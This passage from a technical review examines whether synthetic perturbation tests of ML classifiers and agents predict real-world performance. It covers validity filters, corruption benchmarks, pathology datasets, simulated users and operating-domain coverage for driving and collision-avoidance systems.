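Arif and colleagues measured these scores for all 1,296 settings in each task and showed that a random forest could predict them from the singles and pairs, as it did accuracy. A user can then include a cutoff in a question, for example by asking for the accuracy in all settings with heavy brightness and a KID of at most 0.06. The average prediction error was near zero for three of the tasks but about 0.1 for handwritten digits and traffic signs. An error that large would make a cutoff of 0.06 useless for those two tasks, although a user might well choose a higher one.

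The figure of 0.06 comes from the driving scenes, where Arif and colleagues looked at example pictures and judged that scores up to roughly that level were generally valid. They compare two versions of one scene whose severity levels both add up to 10. The version with all four perturbations has a KID of about 0.04 and looks usable, while the version with only three has a KID of 0.088 and probably isn't. Some settings with a total of 14 still had low scores, so total severity is a poor guide to plausibility.

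Among the small photographs, a person could identify some pictures but not others at the same KID score, and some pictures with higher scores were easier to identify than others with lower scores. This is not surprising, because KID is measured over a whole set of pictures, and noise that hides a small grey bird can leave a large red lorry recognisable. The expert therefore has to choose the cutoff, even though the cutoff was meant to check that expert's test space.

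### What people can still recognise

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked an automatic measure by asking people about images from five test-generation programs. The programs search for images that a classifier gets wrong, some by changing pixels and others by producing new images with a generative model. The programs started from the digit 5 in two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of photographed house numbers, and from photographs of pizza.

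Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had two of them judge each picture. They called a picture valid if people could assign it to one of the classes, even the wrong one. They also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a network to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, then reject any picture that the network rebuilds badly.

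| Pictures | Valid according to people | Valid pictures that kept their label | DAIV's agreement with people | SelfOracle's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 79% | 67% | 83% |
| House numbers | 81% | 38% | 70% | 76% |
| Pizza | 88% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

The percentages are averages over the generators. People recognised most of the pictures, but a recognisable picture is not always a fair test. One generator turned house numbers into other readable house numbers, and only 9 per cent of its valid pictures still showed a 5. The test would record a mistake when a classifier correctly answered "1" to a picture of a 1.

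The shares of valid pictures may be a little too high, because Riccio and Tonella left out every picture on which the two people disagreed, including about a quarter of the house-number pictures. The generators also search for a classifier's weak points, so ordinary blur or fog would probably change fewer labels.

The validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time overall, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. A rule that accepted every picture would have agreed with people about 88 per cent of the time, since people found most of the pictures valid. The validators accepted every pizza photograph, including the ones that people couldn't recognise.

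The clearest failure involved handwritten digits from the generator DeepXplore, which can alter the background. Images in the original dataset have a pure black background, so the validators treated even faint noise as foreign. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 generated pictures that people recognised and accepted all 18 that people found unrecognisable, some of which may have been almost entirely white or black.

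### Typos, synonyms and the amount of change

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), who created the testing toolkit RobTest, tried to judge the validity of altered text from the amount of change alone. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, they asked three annotators whether altered sentences still had the same label and the same relevant meaning. For each kind and amount of change, the annotators judged 50 sentences that had fooled a model, and a majority vote decided whether each was valid. The table gives the share judged valid for four of the eleven kinds of change.

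| Kind of change | Measured as | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos by an attacker | Share of characters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Typos by an ordinary user | Share of words, one typo each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Synonyms | Share of words | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Different word endings | Share of words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

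More change usually meant fewer valid sentences, as the researchers expected, but the kind of change mattered at least as much. Swapping one word in twenty for a synonym left fewer than half of the sentences valid, while changing the endings of four words in five barely reduced the number of valid sentences, so no single limit on the amount of change would suit both.

The synonym figures should also worry TestifAI's users, because its language task includes synonym replacement, which Arif and colleagues describe as preserving meaning. The comparison isn't exact, since the RobTest sentences had all fooled a model and a bad synonym is more likely to do that. Still, a domain expert who lists "synonyms" as a perturbation should check which words the software substitutes. In one of RobTest's examples, a word-replacement attack changed "love" to "hate" in a film review and kept the label "positive".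 The swap changes only one word out of 22, so a score averaged over words, such as BERTScore, may hardly drop.

The RobTest researchers also compared the amount of change with three common filters, which flag grammatical errors, low similarity to the original sentence, or text to which a language model assigns low probability. The amount of change matched the annotators' judgements better than any of the filters, which showed inconsistent trends.

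### What a filter throws away

A filter can also remove good tests. The RobTest paper gives the example of a review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". A filter based on similarity or surprise might reject it as unnatural, although real users often type like this.

The same can happen to the van. The KID measures how far pictures are from the clean ones, and a photograph taken in dense fog through a dirty lens is far from a clean photograph even if it is real. If the engineer sets a strict cutoff, she removes the artificial pictures that resemble this condition and keeps the ones that resemble a slightly dull afternoon. Rare conditions are especially easy to lose because the clean photographs include few examples of them and the engineer remembers few. Models may also fail most on rare inputs, but *CIT4DNN*, which introduced a generator of rare and varied test inputs, reports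 that earlier work on generators had not investigated whether they do.

If a filter deletes a setting from the test, the van can still meet that condition on the road. Suppose severe blur in fog makes up 1 per cent of the van's driving, and the classifier's accuracy is 0.20 there and 0.92 over everything else. Out of 1,000 signs it misreads about 87, including 8 in blurred fog. Deleting the setting raises the reported score from 0.913 to 0.92, but the van still misreads the same 87 signs. The deleted setting is now one of the omitted conditions, whose weight is u.

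RobTest keeps heavily altered sentences but gives them less weight. By default, each step up in the amount of change counts for about half as much as the step below it. This loses less information than a hard cutoff, but the weights reflect how likely a sentence is to be valid, not how often users write such sentences. TestifAI doesn't automatically delete severe settings either. It shows the predicted accuracy next to the predicted quality and lets the user decide.

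The van's engineer could report two scores, one for the settings that pass the cutoff and one for those that fail it, and look at a few dozen pictures from the failing settings. She could also test the cutoff by calculating the KID for a set of real photographs taken in fog. If their KID is above 0.06, the cutoff is too strict for her roads.

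## Whether scores on chosen perturbations predict scores under real conditions

Even if the van's engineer sets her fog levels in metres and throws out the unreadable pictures, she may still not know whether a classifier that performs well on artificial fog will perform well on real fog. Researchers study this by scoring many models on both perturbed pictures and pictures from real conditions, then measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree.

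Researchers usually measure agreement with the Pearson correlation, r. It is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they show no linear trend, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. A high correlation means that models with better scores on the artificial test also tend to do better under real conditions.

Scores in artificial and real fog can correlate strongly even if the artificial fog is a poor imitation, because some models are generally better than others and would score higher in both.

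### Allowing for overall accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a way to remove this effect. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Of these classifiers, 78 were standard, 86 were specially trained or designed to be more robust, and most of the rest were trained on far more data. The conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, several adversarial attacks, and seven sets of real, unaltered images. The real sets included ImageNetV2, which other researchers newly collected by repeating the steps used to build ImageNet's own test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

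For each real set, Taori and colleagues worked out how well an ordinary model should do, given its accuracy on the standard test. They call anything beyond that effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the real set. The function β gives the typical accuracy on the real set for a model with a given standard accuracy. It comes from a line fitted through the 78 standard models, with both accuracies rescaled to spread out values near 0 and 1.

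Suppose classifiers with an accuracy of 0.95 on clear photographs of signs normally get 0.80 on photographs of winter roads. If the van's classifier is one of these and gets 0.84 in winter, its effective robustness is 0.04. Suppose also that classifiers with 0.98 on clear photographs normally get 0.87 in winter. A rival in this second group that gets 0.86 has an effective robustness of −0.01, but it still classifies more winter signs correctly than the van's classifier.

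Effective robustness alone is therefore not enough for the engineer to choose a model. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points. But the ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without it.

Effective robustness is more useful for judging the corruption tests themselves. Taori and colleagues found that specially trained models' robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so the corruption scores accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in effective robustness (the square of the correlation). For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Among standard models, by contrast, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost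 perfectly.

This is strong evidence against treating an average over many corruptions as a general measure of robustness. It is much weaker evidence about whether scores on artificial fog predict scores on real fog, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 are not especially foggy, blurred or noisy. They differ from the original ImageNet photographs in subtle ways that nobody has fully described, and there is no obvious reason why resistance to JPEG compression would help with those differences.

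Better-chosen corruptions might predict real results more closely. Taori and colleagues found that no single corruption consistently predicted the results on all the real sets, but some did much better than others, including brightness and Gaussian blur for the sets of new photographs. Models trained on extra brightness or blur were still not much more robust on those sets, so training on the most predictive corruptions would probably not help.

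### A different list of corruptions

A high score that depends on which corruptions are in the test is unlikely to hold up in deployment. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, checked for this dependence by replacing the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to the originals, measuring similarity by how each corruption shifted a neural network's internal features. They also adjusted the severity levels so that a model with ordinary training made about as many errors on the new corruptions as on the old ones.

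They then compared augmentation methods, which add altered copies of pictures to the training data. All the models they compared were versions of ResNet-50.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on the new list (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 7th to 5th |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 6th to 6th |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 5th to 7th |
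| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 4th to 3rd |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 3rd to 4th |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 2nd to 2nd |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 1st to 1st |

Every method did 0.7 to 7.3 points worse on the new list. Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise to the training pictures, beat ordinary training by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new list. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, so Patch Gaussian's training pictures were very like some of the test pictures.

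Benchmark users usually try to prevent this by removing the exact test corruptions from the training data. Mintun and colleagues show that removing them isn't enough. A model trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies of pictures got much better at handling motion blur, which it had never seen, because overlaid copies look like blur.

The ranking was more stable for models that did not rely mainly on augmentation. Five such models showed no consistent drop on the new list, and only two, which were 0.1 points apart on ImageNet-C, changed places. The van's engineer should therefore ask the supplier what kinds of altered pictures the classifier was trained on. If they resemble her chosen perturbations, she can't assume that a good score will carry over to conditions she left out. Mintun and colleagues suggest glare as a condition that might cause a driving system to fail despite good scores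 on the common benchmarks.

This comparison shows that scores can depend heavily on the choice of corruptions. Both lists are artificial, so it doesn't show which is closer to real conditions.

### Forty corruptions in six categories

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to find out what makes a list of corruptions predictive. They took 40 candidate corruptions from an image-processing library and measured the overlap between each pair, meaning how much training on one helps with the other.

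For two corruptions, such as blur and noise, they train three copies of the same network: one on clean pictures, one with blur added and one with noise added. Let R be the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under a corruption. The overlap score is then

O = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R of the noise-trained network on blur − R of the clean-trained network on blur) / (R of the blur-trained network on blur − R of the clean-trained network on blur) + the same fraction with blur and noise exchanged ] }

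Suppose that on blurred pictures a network trained on clean pictures keeps 0.60 of its accuracy, one trained on noisy pictures keeps 0.75, and one trained on blurred pictures keeps 0.90. Compared with training on clean pictures, training on noise adds 0.15 and training on blur adds 0.30, so the first fraction is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5. If on noisy pictures training on blur gives a quarter of the benefit of training on noise, the second fraction is 0.25, and the overlap score is the average of the two, 0.375.

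Each corruption then has a list of 40 overlap scores. Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar lists, increasing the number of groups until the average correlation within a group passed 0.5, which took six groups. Five groups have a clear theme (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions), and the sixth is a mixture.

They checked the grouping on 21 other models. The models' scores on two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones. Omitting a whole category is therefore a much worse mistake than omitting one corruption within it. The van's engineer would learn little from a fourth kind of blur that she hadn't learned from the first three, but she can learn almost nothing from her blur scores about how the classifier handles a change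 of colour.

Laugros and colleagues next assembled thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from the categories. They measured how well the same 21 models' scores on each benchmark correlated with their scores on five sets of natural images. They defined robustness as the drop in accuracy from clean pictures, except on ImageNet-P, where they used that dataset's own score, based on changes in a model's answers. In the table, the three middle columns are averages over 1,000 random benchmarks, and the last column gives the lower and higher results from the two existing benchmarks.

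| Natural images | Two categories, three corruptions each | Six categories, one each | Six categories, three each | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50 models got wrong) | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.561–0.642 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic versions of objects) | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.437–0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.511–0.641 |
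| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857–0.920 |
| ObjectNet (unusual angles and backgrounds) | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807–0.823 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.650–0.702 |

Covering more categories helped on every set, even when the number of corruptions was fixed at six. One corruption from each category gave a slightly higher average correlation than ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions in benchmarks of 12 so that some categories had many more than others, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

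However, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P both beat the new selections clearly on ImageNetV2 and narrowly on ObjectNet. Of the five test sets, only ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet consist of ordinary, unfiltered photographs, so they are the closest to what a camera on a van records. The new selections did better on drawings, art and photographs picked because a particular network had failed on them. Laugros and colleagues say it would be interesting to find out why ImageNetV2 goes against the trend. The comparison used only 21 models, so differences as small as the one between 0.748 and 0.702 might change with another set of models.

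The correlations on ImageNetV2 are probably much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found because the two studies measured robustness differently. A model's clean accuracy almost determines its accuracy on ImageNetV2, and therefore the size of its drop, so any corruption test on which models with higher clean accuracy suffer smaller drops will show a high correlation. Effective robustness, the measure Taori and colleagues used, removes the influence of clean accuracy. Laugros and colleagues say that the models they compared had similar clean accuracies, but those models range from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on extra data, so some of the influence probably remains.

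The categories are probably more useful to a domain expert than the correlations. An engineer who has listed three blurs and fog can use the categories to see that her list includes no changes in colour or angle. But the categories come from 40 corruptions already available in software, so they would not help her notice that she had missed a condition unlike any of those.

### Street scenes in real weather

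Agnihotri and colleagues made the comparison closest to the van's case, since drawings and photographs from new angles are not much like fog on a road. Their pixel-labelling models were all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes photographed in ordinary weather in and around Germany. The researchers tested the models on Cityscapes pictures with each of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions added, at severity level 3 only, and on ACDC, a set of similar street scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow.

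They scored each model by the overlap between its regions and the correct ones. For each class, such as road or car, they divided the area shared by the two regions by the area covered by either, then averaged over the classes. The mean score over all 15 corruptions correlated at 0.759 with the score on ACDC. Measures based on the share of correctly labelled pixels gave similar correlations, between 0.69 and 0.86.

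Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from this that researchers need not go out and photograph bad conditions, since synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. Their own results for single conditions make that hard to accept:

| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted the results in real snow well, although the authors note that it doesn't look much like real snow to a person. An expert who chose perturbations by appearance might have rejected it. Artificial fog predicted the results in real fog badly. Frost, which lays a translucent picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicted them better, so an expert who matched perturbations to conditions by name would have chosen the worse test for fog.

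ImageNet-C adds fog without regard to distance, which may explain part of the failure. The result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter rather than darker. The 15 corruptions don't include rain, so there was nothing to compare with real rain.

These correlations are rough estimates. The paper lists 26 combinations of network and design for street scenes. Treating each as an independent model gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many of the models are closely related, so the true uncertainty is greater. The gap between fog and frost could be partly due to chance, but the gap between fog and snow is hard to attribute to chance.

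The scores are also not adjusted for each model's overall quality. The model designs date from 2015 to 2023, and the newer ones presumably do better in most conditions, which would raise every correlation. That makes the correlation of 0.759 less impressive and the already low 0.349 for fog even worse.

Averaging over 15 corruptions also hides the failed matches between artificial and real conditions, because it cancels out much of what is specific to each corruption and leaves mostly the model's general quality. An engineer who read only the average would wrongly trust the artificial fog, which matters because her van may well meet more fog than snow.

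### Ranking models and forecasting accuracy

Even if scores in artificial and real fog correlate perfectly, the engineer cannot use the correlation alone to predict how many signs her classifier will misread. Suppose four classifiers have accuracies of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 in artificial fog, and 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 in real fog. The correlation is 1 and the artificial test ranks the classifiers correctly, but it overstates each one's accuracy by 0.30. Adding a constant to all the real scores, or halving the gaps between them, would not change the correlation.

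It does say something about ranking. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that the artificial test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

The share of the spread in real scores that remains after predicting them from the artificial ones is √(1 − r²). For the correlations that Agnihotri and colleagues found, this gives:

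| Comparison | Correlation | Pairs in the right order | Spread left after prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow with real snow | 0.867 | 83% | 50% |
| Mean of all corruptions with ACDC | 0.759 | 77% | 65% |
| Frost with real fog | 0.680 | 74% | 73% |
| Fog with real fog | 0.349 | 61% | 94% |
| Brightness with real night | 0.270 | 59% | 96% |

Scores under artificial fog put pairs of models in the right order only slightly more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A buyer's odds are usually worse than the table suggests, because she is probably choosing between two good models with similar scores rather than two picked at random.

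To predict her classifier's score in real fog from its score in artificial fog, the engineer would need a line relating the two kinds of score. She could fit the line to several models that have both, but it would work only if her classifier followed the same pattern. She would also need photographs taken in real fog, and she could run her classifier directly on those.

She may not need many real photographs. Suppose the accuracies of different classifiers in real fog have a standard deviation of 0.10, and hers is near 0.50. If she predicts her classifier's accuracy from its score on artificial fog, the prediction still has a standard deviation of about 0.094. Testing the classifier on about 30 real photographs would be roughly as precise. Artificial snow predicts accuracy in real snow much better, so matching its precision would take about 100 photographs. These figures assume that the photographs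 are independent, and 30 taken on the same morning would give much less information.

A small real sample is an easy way to check whether scores on artificial fog predict scores on real fog. It can't fully replace the artificial test, because it won't contain every combination of fog and blur, and its fog can't be thickened to find where the classifier fails.

### Slides from different hospitals

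In some fields, researchers can test models on differences that arise in ordinary practice. Pathology laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in their own ways, so their slides look different. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PathoROB, a benchmark built from such slides, so nobody had to specify perturbations or severity levels for it.

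PathoROB has four datasets with about 100,000 small image patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as tissue or cancer types, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that helped build it. Kömen and colleagues chose the patches to compare the influence of biology with that of the hospital, and tested 20 foundation models.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced the robustness index. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and patches with similar lists are neighbours. The paper's index measures whether a patch's 50 nearest neighbours tend to share its biology or its hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above one, which meant that cancer type had more influence than the hospital.

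In the newer benchmark, none of the 20 models was fully robust. A simple classifier could identify the hospital an image came from with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy, using the numbers a model produced for that image. In one case, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue. Models with a lower robustness index also tended to perform worse on slides from other centres. Correcting the images or the models' numbers afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

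A chosen list of perturbations can also leave out differences that occur in real diagnostic slides. Kömen and colleagues describe earlier work in which Filiot and colleagues put the same slides through different stains and scanners and saw large changes in the models' numbers. Stain and scanner are the differences most people would think of, but the comparison did not include tissue fixation, section thickness or section quality, which also vary in practice. A benchmark made of slides from many hospitals, such as PathoROB, includes such differences whether or not anyone has thought of them.

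If a model does badly on slides from one hospital, the cause could be the stain, the scanner, the way the surgeon took the tissue or several of these at once, and a test on real slides can't easily separate them. A simulation can change the stain alone. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* applied four simulated staining conditions to 306 models that predict a genetic feature of tumours called microsatellite instability. A model's performance under the reference conditions was only weakly related to its robustness to the simulated stains, with a correlation of −0.28, so a laboratory could not have relied on picking the most accurate model instead of running the stain test.

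A pathologist could usefully combine the two kinds of test by choosing the range of simulated stains, running 20 models on them, and checking whether the models rank in the same order as they do on real slides. If they did not, the range might be wrong, or something other than the stain might matter more.

Rankings seem to carry over from one set of real slides to another. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a different robustness measure and reports a correlation of about 0.90 between the rankings of 20 models on different datasets. This is encouraging for a hospital without its own benchmark, but the hospital still can't tell from a ranking how many errors to expect. A laboratory with an unusual stain or an old scanner also may not resemble any of the 34 centres.

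### Artificial and real users

In language, Belinkov and Bisk compared artificial changes to single words with natural ones from text that people wrote, and found that robustness to one kind carried over only partly to the other, according to Taori and colleagues. A model that handles randomly swapped letters may still do poorly on the mistakes people make.

The gap between test and real conditions is larger for agents, because the user takes part in a whole conversation. In τ-bench, a common benchmark, an agent handles customer-service requests such as returning an order, while a language model plays the customer. The model's instructions serve as a perturbation list, since they determine how vague, impatient or confused the customer will be.

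*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users varied less and cooperated more than the people. They gave more information at the start, asked for clarification in different ways and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded. The language models also tended to rate the agent higher than people did, so using a language model as the judge would not reveal the problem.

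A tester could try to correct for this by instructing the simulated customer to hold back information or complain. But the tester would need to know how often real customers do so, and the best source is probably a sample of the company's own conversations.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. All the interface perturbations in ToolRobustBench lowered success by 6 points on average, so the choice of simulator can affect success more than a deliberately chosen perturbation does.

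Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's success rate on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. If a test had equal numbers of each and the errors were 10 points in each direction, they would cancel out and the overall success rate would be correct. But a company whose customers mostly bring moderately difficult problems would expect too much from the agent if it relied on the simulated score for those problems.

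Simulated users also represented some people less accurately than others, and did worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The agent also failed in different ways with simulated users than with real people. Seshadri and colleagues could see this only because they recruited people from several countries. A company with customers in India could run the same check by giving a few dozen of them the tasks it gives its simulated customers and comparing where the agent fails.

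## Showing that tests cover the declared operating domain

The van's engineer may have to convince a safety assessor that she has tested enough. The assessor can ask for tests across the operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer declared, but not for tests of everything that might happen on a road.

### From a declaration to combinations

An ODD for automated driving can include limits on weather, geography, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic, according to a definition from the engineering body SAE quoted in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024). The van's manufacturer might declare an ODD of city streets by day or night, at up to 50 kilometres an hour, with visibility of at least 100 metres.

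To test against this declaration, the engineer turns each condition into a parameter with a range, such as speed from 0 to 50 kilometres an hour. She then works out how the parameters depend on one another. Some dependencies are exact. At 50 kilometres an hour and a shutter time of a fiftieth of a second, the van moves 28 centimetres during each exposure, so she can calculate this movement instead of treating it as a separate parameter. Others are tendencies, such as fog being more common at night, and she needs records to find out how strong they are. Finally, she divides each range into bins. One bin from each parameter makes a combination, just as one severity level from each perturbation makes a setting.

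Completeness is the extent to which the tests reach every combination of conditions in the declared domain. Representativeness is the extent to which the tests contain conditions in the proportions found in use. An invented test set for the van has the first property and lacks the second:

| Condition | Share of the van's driving | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 70% | 250 |
| Clear night | 25% | 250 |
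| Foggy day | 4% | 250 |
| Foggy night | 1% | 250 |

Every combination has photographs, but half of the photographs show fog, which makes up only 5 per cent of the driving. A test set can also have roughly the right proportions but miss a combination. If the engineer repeatedly drew 100 photographs at random from the van's journeys, more than a third of the samples would contain no photograph of a foggy night.

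Wrong proportions are easier to repair than missing conditions. If she knows the operational profile, she can use it to weight the four scores afterwards, but weighting can't produce a score for a condition she never photographed.

### A method for a collision-avoidance system

VerticalCAS is an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Neural networks can produce this advice, and anyone who wants to certify such a network in Europe will have to show the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that the tests cover its ODD. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), at the German Aerospace Center, propose a procedure in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*:

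1. Group related parameters. For example, the type and intensity of rain or snow could become one parameter. The engineers must check that this doesn't hide a dangerous difference.
2. Separate deterministic dependencies, which follow from physics, from random ones, which engineers have to estimate from data.
3. Use the deterministic dependencies to remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. Engineers may also remove very unlikely combinations, but only if the certification authority agrees.
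4. Cut the remaining ranges into bins, with finer bins where the risk is higher.
5. Divide the number of combinations that the tests have reached by the number that remain. The result must be 1.
6. List the combinations that no test has reached, turn them into new scenarios, run those and count again.

VerticalCAS has five inputs: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Stefani and colleagues assume the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level. They count a vertical gap of less than 100 feet at the closest point as a near collision.

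The main physical constraint comes from how fast an aircraft can change altitude. At the maximum of 3,200 feet a minute, it covers about 53 feet a second. With τ seconds left, the largest gap that can still end in a near collision is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

in feet, where 1,500 is the edge of the declared domain. With 10 seconds left this is 633 feet, so the method requires no test of two aircraft that are 1,000 feet apart at that point. From about 26 seconds upwards, the constraint removes nothing. A further constraint removes encounters in which the vertical gap is growing.

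Each bin covers 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet a minute of vertical speed or one second of time, which gives 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations. The two constraints rule out 60.2 per cent of them, leaving 76,416. Stefani and colleagues checked 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations and found that they covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6 per cent. They had expected a low figure, because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of the other 74,415 is probably the most useful result, since each entry describes a test that someone can run.

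The case study does not test much of the method. It had only five inputs, too few to be worth grouping, and the dependencies that mattered were all deterministic. Stefani and colleagues also assumed that risk was the same everywhere, so they divided each parameter into bins of equal size. They call the study a proof of concept and plan to try the remaining steps on a larger ODD.

### Whether the reduction keeps every dangerous combination

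The reduction used by Stefani and colleagues can remove a near collision, although they say it preserves all safety-relevant combinations. Suppose an aircraft is 20 feet below a level intruder and sinking at 300 feet a minute, 10 seconds before the two are closest. The method removes this encounter as harmless because the vertical gap is growing. But the aircraft sinks only another 50 feet in that time, so the gap at the closest point is 70 feet, which is within their own threshold for a near collision.

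The same constraint removes cases in which bad advice would create the danger. For example, an aircraft that is 300 feet below an intruder and descending is safe unless the network advises its pilot to climb. Tests of a system that gives advice therefore need to include cases in which the correct advice is to continue on the current path.

This weakness affects most of the reported saving. The altitude limit removes only about 20 per cent of the combinations, leaving 152,832, and the constraint on growing gaps then halves that number. The altitude limit is much easier to defend because it uses the fastest possible climb or descent, though engineers would have to widen it if the intruder could also change altitude.

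A much larger reduction came before the 60 per cent one. Dividing all five inputs into bins gave 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues cut these to 192,000 by fixing the intruder's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice, which they consider a matter of consistency rather than of the encounter's geometry. That may be a fair simplification for a demonstration. But tests that reached all 76,416 combinations left after both reductions would cover about 0.14 per cent of the original number, and would not show what the network does when the intruder is climbing or when the network's last advice was to descend.

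A combination also counts as covered once a single scenario falls inside it, even if the advice was wrong. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### A category that nobody listed

Coverage is measured only against the parameters that someone listed, so it doesn't show whether any are missing. The van's test set covered all four combinations. If a colleague points out that the sun can be high or low by day, the number of combinations rises to six. The engineer took all her daytime photographs around noon, so the same photographs now cover four of the six, and her coverage falls from 100 to 67 per cent.

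De Gelder and colleagues developed measures for recorded driving that partly address this problem. They split the recordings into scenarios, sort these into categories such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study), and attach tags such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

Their tag-based coverage measures how much of the domain the data cover. The tags should come from the description of the ODD. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number wanted for each pair, then

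tag-based coverage = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over every pair of tag and category. Their time-based coverage measures how much of the data the list of categories covers. It is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario on the list.

De Gelder and colleagues measured tag-based and time-based coverage on HighD, a set of drone recordings of over 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They used ten scenario categories and 18 tags, and each of the 180 category-tag pairs had at least ten scenarios, so tag-based coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10. But only about 75 per cent of the recorded time belonged to any category. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything the categories described. When they added a category for having no vehicle in front, time-based coverage rose to 100 per cent.

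Only time-based coverage could have revealed this omission, because it divides by all the recorded time, including moments that fit no category. Tag-based coverage divides by the number of listed pairs, which can't include a missing category. The ten categories were only an illustration, but the omission resembles the hospital teams' omitted doses because driving with nobody in front is so ordinary that it is easy to forget.

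De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" would give full coverage but no useful information. If the van's engineer has a category for clear daylight, every minute of glare will count as covered. Software that wrongly detects scenarios can also raise the coverage figure. And the measure can't identify situations that are absent from the recordings, so analysing motorway videos won't show that roundabouts are missing from the list.

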